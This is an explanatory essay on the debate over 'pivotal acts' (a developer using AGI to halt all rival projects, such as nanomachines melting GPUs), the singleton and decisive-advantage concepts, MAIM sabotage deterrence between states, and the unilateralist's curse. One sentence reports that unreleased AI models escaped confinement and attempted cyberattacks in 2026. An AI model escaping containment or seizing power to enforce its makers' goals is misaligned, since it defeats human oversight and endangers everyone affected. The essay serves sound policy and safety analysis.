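# Pivotal acts or international agreement: the debate over how to stop AGI

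## What it means for one actor to stop AGI, and the argument for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a machine as having common sense and being able to learn, reason and plan effectively across many domains. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers or humanity want, and an AI that does not do so is unaligned.

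Some researchers expect that an unaligned AGI would kill everyone and that several organisations will become able to build one within a short time of each other. A few of them have concluded that the first careful developer should use its own AI to stop every other AGI project, a step they call a pivotal act. Others who take the danger just as seriously answer that this plan is itself dangerous and that states should halt AGI through laws and treaties. The best-known advocate of the pivotal act was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and most of the early argument took place in essays and comment threads on internet forums.

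### Pivotal acts and "melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He keeps the definition narrow because he expects people to stretch it. For example, a researcher who wants a grant to study unemployment among truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile, which starts AI arms races. That may be true, but the study would be only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome.

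Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on as before. A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing is enormously significant but, in his scheme, not necessarily good, because it also rules out the red aces.

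In the debate over stopping AGI, "pivotal act" has a narrower meaning: an act by one actor, usually using AI, that ends the danger rather than delaying it. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, describes the task as an act that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world".

The stock example is "burn all GPUs" or "melt all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train and run large AI systems. An AGI designs nanomachines, molecular-scale robots, that spread over the Earth and destroy these chips. Yudkowsky calls this unrealistic and does not advocate it. The machines would have to work in the open without hurting people or vital infrastructure, and getting an AI to manage that safely would be much harder than the easiest pivotal act he says he can see. He uses the example because every real candidate lies outside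 the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will discuss in polite politics. When a listener is outraged, he can truthfully answer that he would not do that particular thing, and that it is only "a mild overestimate" of the power required. In a comment on AI researcher Andrew Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that he chose a frightening example to be frank, since such plans sound milder when their proponents leave them vague.

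Destroying the chips once would not qualify. It would cause only an expensive delay, because the factories that made them could make more, and governments would have strong reasons to pay for it. Yudkowsky's fuller version therefore has the nanomachines melt the GPU farms and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That, he wrote, suspends AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". But ordinary processors can do much of the same work more slowly, and chip designers could study what the nanomachines detect and build an accelerator that escapes them. Whoever performed the act would have to keep watching and responding. The word "act" is therefore a little misleading, since ending the danger would take a lasting power to enforce a ban, beginning with the melting of the GPUs.

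### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom called that kind of power a decisive strategic advantage. The leading AI project has one when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He used a simple calculation to show how a modest head start could grow into such an advantage. In his example, a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point at which the AI itself does most of the work of improving itself, and three more from there. A rival starts six months behind, so it reaches the point of self-driven improvement at month fifteen, three months after the leader has a strong superintelligence. From month twelve on, the leader could disable its rival.

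Later writers mostly apply the term to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which advanced AI yields new weapons and defences strong enough to give their owner a decisive strategic advantage. It cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead of only months could be enough.

The other term, "singleton", describes a state of the world rather than a lead over rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By definition, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, as would a democratic world republic, a friendly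 superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it.

A drastic action against AI may fit none of these terms. Suppose a laboratory destroys the world's AI chips one night and the police arrest its staff in the morning. The laboratory has not performed a pivotal act, because the chips will be replaced. It did not have a decisive strategic advantage if a police force could overpower it, and no singleton has formed.

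A state can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States after 1945, which had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and may have been able to dictate to every other country, but did not. He lists reasons why people hold back in that position, including risk aversion, moral limits and uncertainty about how the attempt would turn out. He doubts that these would restrain an AI, and the management journal Dialogue Review repeats this point when it discusses the nuclear comparison.

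A world body able to enforce a ban on AGI everywhere is harder to classify, because it would end the danger but no single actor would have brought that about. Critch calls this route a pivotal process, in which many separate acts by several states and institutions produce the outcome. Whether the body is also a singleton depends on how far its power reaches. An inspectorate with authority only over computer chips would not set taxes or borders, which counts against calling it a singleton. But Bostrom, in his 2014 book, counts any strong set of global norms as a singleton if it includes effective means of enforcing itself and can solve all the major problems of global coordination. A regime that could force every great power to give up AGI could probably force them to give up much else.

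The concept of a singleton is neutral between the two routes. Bostrom lists problems that a singleton could solve but a world of independent powers might be unable to, including arms races, a scramble to colonise space that uses up shared resources, and evolutionary pressures with dreadful results. He also lists the danger that a single state, group or individual gains a decisive technological lead, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm or rob the rest of humanity. This danger is awkward for anyone who hopes to act alone. Bostrom observes that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

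But Bostrom also sees a risk that the singleton could turn out bad. A bad state can lose its people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or learn from better-run neighbours. A singleton has no other states to check it in these ways, so "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". He also warns that creating one by force is costly and risky while opponents still have significant power, though he grants that trying to prevent one can be costly too.

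Both unilateral action and international agreement had advocates while the United States was the only nuclear power. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency under the United Nations, with no veto for the great powers. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet bloc could expect to be outvoted. Either policy might have led to a singleton if it had worked. The AGI debate is largely the same dispute over how such a power comes into being and who controls it afterwards.

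### The argument for acting alone

The argument starts from the premise that unaligned AGI would be fatal. Its defenders apply this only to systems past some level of ability, where a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The MIRI essay emphasizes this point most. Engineers normally solve hard problems by failing many times, but with AGI they must succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks people would succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

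The second premise is that others will build AGI soon after the first developer does. GPUs are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker actors gradually become able to do what only the leader could do before. Yudkowsky says that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at six months. He does not derive these numbers, but they are not outlandish. Bostrom compared six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to multiple-warhead missiles, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by one to 60 months. Theft could shorten the gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the major AI companies will not soon be secure enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing their models.

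The argument also needs a third premise, that persuasion and regulation will not stop the others in time. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky mentions having written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful machines only at one hidden base, but remarks that "Earth was never going to go down that route". *AGI Ruin* argues that if the powerful actors all merely refrain from building AGI, they only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Treaty advocates propose such a halt, and Yudkowsky himself called for an international one in *TIME* in 2023. Critch, among others, disputes the third premise outright.

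The fourth premise is that an AI limited enough to be safe could still take one decisive action. Without it, the first three premises describe a problem with no solution. A developer who could fully align a superintelligence might ask it to solve the problem, but almost nobody expects the first developer to achieve full alignment. Proponents hope that aligning an AI for one enormous task is easier than aligning it for everything.

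On this argument, the first careful developer should therefore carry out the act while few or no others have AGI. Being careful here includes being right about its own AI, about how close its rivals are and about the act. The developer would make all three judgments alone, which is the situation researchers warn about in work on the unilateralist's curse.

The second and fourth premises are also in tension. If rivals are only months behind, the act is urgent, but the leader has only months to align an AI strong enough to perform it. A long lead gives more time for alignment, but also for diplomacy. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest when the lead is long enough to make the AI safe but too short to persuade governments.

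### Could a limited AI do it?

A "limited" AI could be weak, or it could be powerful but confined to one job. Yudkowsky argues that a weak one would not be enough. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he writes in *AGI Ruin*, meaning that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop everyone else's AGI. If a modest tool were enough, he argues, people could already stop AGI. They cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. So the AI would have to find what its makers could not have found, and weakness would not keep such an AI safe. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

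The remaining option is a powerful AI confined to one job. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out the pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that. They can train a system safely only on tasks where failure is inexpensive and harmless, and its good behaviour must then carry over to a task where failure is neither. He points out that developers could not make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, if only because people would notice. He thought that the fourth premise described what was needed and that no one knew how to supply it, so the essay that made the pivotal act famous does not recommend performing one.

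Critics think the job is even bigger than this. The day after the act, every government would regard the team as an enemy, and the nearest one could seize the AI and use it for its own ends. To survive, the team would need an AI that can hold off the world's armed forces. To keep anyone from rebuilding, the team would have to govern, take over the existing governments, or persuade them all, for as long as people want computers. An AI that its makers could trust with all that would be hardly easier to align than one they could trust with anything, so most of the advantage claimed in the fourth premise would be lost.

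Research on competition between states gives this some support. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the ability of nuclear powers to threaten retaliation. A laboratory that planned to defy those powers would also have to undermine that ability, and it would have no army of its own. *Against racing to AGI* adds that robotics has progressed slowly compared with the rest of AI, so it might be a long time before factories could build even a brilliant design. Some critics of the pivotal act emphasize this delay most. They say that intelligence can invent a machine overnight, but somebody still has to set up the supply chain, and the secret gets out in the meantime.

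Yudkowsky replies that if nanomachines can find and melt GPUs, it is probably not much harder to make them melt other things, or to show credibly that they could, and that a team with that ability would be hard to arrest. His reply addresses the objection about survival but concedes the one about scale, because the AI would then have to be a weapon that can intimidate any state. Other defenders suggest acts that need not provoke governments, such as spreading AI-written propaganda or releasing nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate and do nothing except destroy GPUs. Critics respond that propaganda strong enough to move every government amounts to ruling them, and that engineers would find a way around whatever definition of a GPU the nanomachines used.

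A state could also sponsor the project. Yudkowsky has imagined Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. It was the least implausible scenario he could picture, but he did not see how the world would realistically get there, even with the alignment problem solved. He expected that none of the companies' owners or their governments would knowingly go along. A small state that had a half-aligned AGI and had just destroyed a great deal of other people's property would also come under enormous pressure to give up the AGI.

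The most developed alternative to destroying hardware is to emulate human brains. A participant in the discussion of Critch's essay proposed using AGI to build fast, accurate emulations and running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies could track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. Yudkowsky had earlier described a version with fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a six-month lead over the next laboratory would give each of them 5,000 years to work on alignment. He considered this pivotal because it would change what the outcome depended on, though he noted that the researchers might still fail.

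This plan appeals because it leaves the hard moral and political judgments to human minds, so the AI needs to be trustworthy only about brains and scanners. Sceptics doubt that this is a small requirement, since an AI able to master neuroscience would already be very general. They also argue that by the time anyone can run human minds on computers, somebody can probably build an AI that surpasses them. One suggested workaround is to have the AI build only the scanning equipment, which people would test on increasingly complex animals before any human used it, but its proposer conceded that the hardware would probably arrive too late.

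Even if the emulations worked, the objection about governments would remain. Fifty fast emulated researchers who solved alignment could publish the solution and hope that every laboratory adopted it. If some did not, the emulations would have to monitor and disable projects in countries that had never agreed to such interference, and they would need enough power to do so without being stopped or punished.

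## How rivals react to a plan to act alone

In two essays in 2022, Critch argued that a plan to carry out a pivotal act creates danger as soon as a laboratory adopts it, years before the act itself. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that humanity needs some way to stop unsafe projects. But he thought that intending to shut down everyone else by force would by itself make both the laboratory and its rivals more dangerous.

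### Harm before the act

Critch argues that a laboratory planning to break into or destroy other people's computers would need staff who are willing to do that, or at least to tolerate it. These staff would treat neighbouring institutions as adversaries, and those institutions would stop cooperating with them. Trust inside the laboratory would suffer too. A small team can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, a newcomer's ordinary doubts start to look like disloyalty. The chief executive would also have reason to worry that an employee willing to violate a competitor's property for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

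If the team did obtain a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. That would leave them less time to check whether the system was aligned.

Competitors would probably hear of the plan, because staff move between laboratories. They might fear for their physical safety, or fear that the laboratory planning to act alone would destroy the world by mistake. They also have their own theories of alignment and want some say over the future. Critch expects them to race to build AGI first and take more risks in doing so.

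Critch offers this as a prediction, without a case study. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts, but he reported that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the most successful laboratories, did not. Some readers doubted the claim about racing, since companies already have so many reasons to race that a rival's hidden plan might add little pressure. Another reader agreed that nobody should start a company to perform a pivotal act, but thought that a conscientious team that found itself able to perform one should go ahead. This reader argued that unscrupulous teams would ignore any norm against it, and that conscientious teams that trusted one another would not need to race. But the teams would have to recognise one another as conscientious, and Critch expects a plan to act alone to destroy that trust.

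### Who has to do the stopping

Critch also thought the argument for acting alone contained a fallacy. He accepted that disaster would probably follow if the first group to build a safe AGI allowed other projects to continue, but he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". It then no longer follows that the first group must destroy the others' hardware, because someone else could stop the other projects.

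He expected a company to develop other surprising abilities before it reached AGI. The company could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He even favoured giving humanity the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a country was developing one recklessly. But he objected to AGI developers planning and building those means themselves.

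John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked how a demonstration was supposed to lead governments to a joint ban when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study how it might become more dangerous. *Gain-of-function research* (Schmidt, 2021) describes two laboratories that altered the H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air among ferrets. The natural virus kills 60 percent of the people it infects, but it spreads only to those who eat or handle infected poultry. The US National Institutes of Health held a meeting about the results in 2012, but no worldwide ban followed. Wentworth pointed out that the world already had frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. He also thought this research should be easier to ban than AGI, because everyone understands a plague and nobody stands to make a fortune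 from the research.

Yudkowsky made the same challenge more bluntly, calling Critch's emergency tools "obviously impossible in real life" and telling him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be much easier.

The comparison rests on one case, which is weak evidence of how governments treat dangerous technologies in general. Several participants also thought that governments would feel more threatened by AI than by virology, particularly if someone demonstrated an AI able to overthrow a government. Others replied that Covid had severely strained the United States and China. A year after his comment, Wentworth conceded that events had moved the world "marginally closer" to governments stopping AI work, though he still expected no ban.

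American policy on gain-of-function research has changed too. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, says scientists kept the argument largely among themselves until Covid, and that by early 2025 President Trump was preparing to crack down. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson discusses the executive order that followed in *Biosomething*. An order by one government falls well short of the ban Yudkowsky had in mind. It also came only after a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody would survive the equivalent accident with AGI. The case therefore gives Critch some evidence that governments can change course, but little evidence that a harmless demonstration would persuade them to.

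### Which route is likelier to work?

Wentworth complained more generally, in the discussion thread *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, that Critch had listed the costs of aiming to act alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He argued that an opponent of acting alone has to show either that it would not reduce the risk of extinction much more than the joint route would, or that it would be so bad that a higher risk of extinction is worth accepting. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the intention behind it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without first causing fear and panic in other laboratories. Wentworth answered that he had allowed for these reactions and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success "by multiple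 orders of magnitude", which outweighed everything else.

He did not show how he reached that figure, and even a very large ratio would not settle the matter. Suppose the joint route has one chance in 10,000 of working and acting alone has one in 100. Acting alone is then a hundred times more likely to succeed, but it still fails 99 times out of 100, and those failures bring the mistrust and racing that Critch predicts. If these raise the chance of extinction by two percentage points, the plan does more harm than good. But if extinction is almost certain anyway, the plan can hardly make things worse. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely people think disaster is if nobody attempts a pivotal act.

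The participants also disagreed about consent. One compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth preferred the analogy of a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He said he would obviously release it if it worked as claimed, because official approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. But he had asked readers to assume the technical problems were solved. A developer with a new AGI could not assume that, and its rivals would have even less reason to assume it.

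### The pivotal process and the force behind it

In his second essay, Critch illustrated what he would prefer with an "AI immune system": a much more secure internet, together with a network of devices that physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch thinks the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece, nobody has to raise the alarm about a group that plans to transform the world on its own, and no laboratory has to recruit people who think like "villains". He took that word from Wentworth, who sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains because he thinks trying to be good leads them into stupid decisions. Critch did not predict that the process would succeed,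 and he left open whether his example would be enough to make the world safe.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch had left out the coercion. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and what would keep the resulting "world global dictatorship" friendly to its citizens.

A participant who designed secure computer systems warned that a network based in the United States would have to attack another country if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and that the detection might be a false alarm. Another pointed out that imprecise detectors would either shut down harmless computers or miss a careful AI. Precise ones would need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and each update would give an attacker another way in.

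These replies show that Critch's example still needs force, though not necessarily as much as a pivotal act would. States that agree to the system can install it on their own territory under their own laws, which leaves only the holdouts to coerce. If most major powers join, there may be few holdouts. If one nuclear power refuses, the others face much the same problem as a laboratory acting alone, except that they have armies and some claim to legitimacy. Advocates of a treaty also have to deal with these holdouts.

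Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to Critch's use of the word "safer", which can mean either that a policy causes less harm itself or that less harm follows once people adopt it. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented the harm bad tests would have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger thought a norm against pivotal acts might make the laboratories that obeyed it a little less dangerous, though he wasn't sure. He was far more doubtful that it would make humanity safer, because he expected someone's AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless a pivotal act or process came first. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so every extra committee would leave the careful ones less time for alignment or tempt them to skip it.

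He welcomed the search for pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. If such an act turns out to be necessary, the people who have to decide on it will do better after others have spent years examining the options in public. This is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts, and it does not conflict with Critch's warning about laboratories that plan them. But a rival who reads a laboratory's detailed public analysis cannot easily tell whether it is scholarship or preparation.

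One critic of Bensinger put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would solve the problem at about 2 to 5 percent. He thought the concept drew attention away from many smaller changes that might add up, and that people who are almost certain of doom naturally favour high-variance gambles. Bensinger rejected that description. He saw a pivotal act as a specific solution that might be needed for a specific problem, and he wanted to know whether any such act was necessary.

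### States that try to stay ahead

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China were cited in the debate as evidence that governments take AI more seriously than virology. They are also an attempt by one state to slow another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of AI in general became concern about China in particular, and led to sweeping export controls in October 2022 and support for American companies pursuing AGI.

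In 2024 Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each argued for this kind of lead. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needed a comfortable margin over China partly for safety, because a leader with a rival close behind cannot risk slowing down when its systems become dangerous. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined, until its opponents saw that accepting terms was better for them than competing.

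Anthropic renewed the argument in May 2026, warning that authoritarian governments could set the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. By September, after unreleased models at leading companies had escaped confinement and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for slower development. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (2026) also wanted both to beat China in technology and to work with it on the risks.

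In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner of such a race is supposed to do next. If the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China and then stands by, China reaches it too, and the United States has gained only time. If the United States uses its lead to stop China, it is performing a pivotal act, but as a government rather than a laboratory. The lead might still be worth having if the United States used it to work on alignment or to negotiate, which was part of Aschenbrenner's case, but China cannot know in advance how the United States will use it.

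So far China does not seem to have reacted as desperately as Critch would predict. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production, accepts that its models may lag somewhat in the meantime, and concentrates on putting AI to use. If that is right, a moderate American lead has not caused panic. That may change if China comes to believe that the lead is about to become permanent.

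The United States and China already distrust each other. A July paper from the NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, contends that China gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up, so even a Chinese proposal for restraint looks like a manoeuvre. Before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the obstacle.

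Some Americans hope that a larger lead would bring China to an agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes this argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). He estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead and thinks China still believes it can overtake them. He finds no case in the history of arms control of a trailing state accepting limits on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate 1,846 intermediate-range missiles while the United States eliminated 846, after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to keep competing. McGuire therefore advises the United States to convince China that it cannot catch up, and then to negotiate.

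In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) reported in November that Washington wanted to extend its lead to as much as two years before negotiating. The column attributes this to unnamed policymakers but follows McGuire's article closely, in places word for word. McGuire was giving advice as a former official, so the column is poor evidence of the government's policy. In any case, Trump had already received Xi in September, with AI expected to be on the agenda.

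Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would ever sign an agreement that left it permanently in second place, though they too want the United States to use threats to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. The Soviet precedent does not remove that doubt, because Gorbachev gave up one class of missile and kept a nuclear arsenal that could still destroy the United States. A country that conceded superintelligence to its rival might have no comparable protection.

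### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that is falling behind could also wreck the leader's project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction".

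Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. A state that did this first might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If it kept control of the result, it could develop weapons that dominate its rivals and perhaps undermine their nuclear deterrents, and no promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. If it lost control, the AI would threaten its rivals and allies as well as the state itself. A rival loses either way, so it has reason to sabotage the project before it gets that far. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat credible because large AI projects are hard to hide or protect. A leader who foresees sabotage may decide not to try.

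To keep the threat from leading to war, they recommend that states say which activities would provoke them, respond in gradual steps and give one another a way to verify what they are doing. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishing an attack afterwards, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear bomb.

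Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, replied that a state would lose its project if it halted under threat, and would lose about the same if it continued and was sabotaged. David Abecassis likewise thought sabotage too light a penalty to deter a determined state. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if a state that stops is certain to end up without a superintelligence, and the worst that can happen if it races is the same, then any chance that the sabotage fails is a reason to race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that by refusing to negotiate it would reveal its intentions and justify "sober next steps". These consequences give a state more reason to stop, but mostly because they raise the prospect of a wider conflict, which MAIM was meant to prevent.

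Other critics concentrated on what states can know. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage while they were only months apart. Jason Ross Arnold warned that rivals cannot observe AI development well and that sudden advances may surprise them. Rehman and colleagues feared that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence. Abecassis thought that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cited projections of months to years and argued that a recursion could multiply a small lead. They also said that the race to superintelligence creates a danger of miscalculation with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but a state that has prepared for sabotage and announced what would trigger it may also find the sabotage easier to carry out.

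They make a better case that the threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to try. Unlike an attack on a power grid, an AI project advances gradually and has many harmless uses, so a state could cross an ambiguous line without believing it had.

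Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. A laboratory planning a pivotal act could make almost the same argument, since it too would be stopping others from doing something that might kill its own people.

MAIM applies the reasoning behind Critch's prediction to states, but does not confirm the prediction. Both arguments hold that others will feel threatened by anyone who seeks the power to stop or dominate them, and will act on that fear before anyone uses the power. Neither argument yet rests on an observed case of a state sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence. Mahmood mentions Ukrainian drone strikes that damaged three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia. The strikes show that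 such buildings are vulnerable, but not how a state at peace would respond to a rival's AI.

Critch expects frightened laboratories to race harder and take more risks, while Hendrycks and Khoja hope that frightened states will hold one another back long enough to agree on inspections. States can do this more easily than laboratories because they have spies, armed forces and long experience of deterring one another. But under MAIM, as under the pivotal act, each party decides for itself when a project is dangerous enough to attack, and one mistaken state can start a conflict.

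## The unilateralist's curse: why well-meaning actors act too often

One party's mistake can decide the outcome for everyone even when all the parties mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens more often than one would expect. In one of its examples, about geoengineering, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Each nation considers separately whether the benefits would exceed the costs. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree.

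The nation that acts in this example is the one with the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of twenty estimates is probably too favourable. This happens even though no nation is selfish or especially foolish. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who values an item most highly wins it and therefore often overpays.

### The model

Let V be the true value of an initiative to the common good, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Each of N actors could carry it out alone. Each actor's estimate of V is V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

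If V is negative, an actor acts mistakenly when its error is larger than −V. One actor avoids this mistake with probability F(−V), and all N avoid it with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead with the harmful initiative 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five, 82.2% with ten, and 96.8% with the twenty nations of the example. The actors in the larger groups are just as competent, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

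The pessimists' errors do not cancel the optimists' errors, because a pessimist cannot stop anyone. If V is +1, a group of five misses the opportunity only if all five misjudge it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. If the harm is larger, with V at −2, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls to 10.9%. The curse is therefore most damaging when the harm is small enough, compared with the errors, for a competent person to miss it.

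### Following the principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a remedy called the principle of conformity. Anyone who acts for the common good and could start or spoil an initiative alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways people can follow the principle: deliberating together, adjusting their own beliefs, or deferring to the group on whether to act.

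Deliberation means the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This works well when it is possible, but the actors may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after a full briefing. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share. A laboratory considering a pivotal act would have this problem, since consulting its rivals would reveal the plan to them.

An actor that cannot consult anyone can still adjust its beliefs. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case all the others have considered the initiative and decided against it. It should therefore estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that it alone is in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high that estimate should be before an actor goes ahead. They assume that the true values of initiatives and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a normal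 distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that everyone knows this and uses the same rule. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. The threshold rises because the highest of four estimates is likely to be further above the truth than the higher of two. If four actors all use a threshold of 1 instead of zero, the chance that a harmful initiative with a true value of −1 goes ahead falls from 49.9% to 8.8%, while a good one with a true value of +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time.

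Few people reason like this, as the paper concedes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what would happen if they did. If everyone follows their own impression, an actor who is the only one in favour should conclude that it has missed something and hold back. But if everyone holds back whatever their impression, the others' inaction carries no information, and the actor should trust its own impression. One solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. For fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time, and who consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, the right frequency is about 15%. A harmful initiative still goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if everyone follows their impression. A majority vote among the same fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

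Voting is a form of deference, in which actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In the paper's words, they "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias, because only one person's errors would count. More practical rules are to obey existing laws and institutions, to hold a vote, or, if that is impossible, to imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. Obeying national law is not enough when an initiative affects the whole world, because the nation with the most favourable view will permit it.

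Bostrom and his co-authors also leave open who should vote. If only those able to carry out the initiative vote, the result may favour it, because others may have thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A laboratory that had refused to build AGI for safety reasons would then have no say in how another laboratory used its AGI, and neither would the billions of people affected.

### Does the model fit a pivotal act?

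The curse arises only when several actors are able to act, and the argument for acting alone assumes a developer who acts while few or no others have AGI. A sole developer would avoid the curse but could still be wrong. But the count should include developers who become capable later. If the first developer declines to act, the decision passes to the second, and Yudkowsky expected five more to become capable within two years. The first developer's refusal makes the second more cautious only if the second hears of it and takes it as evidence.

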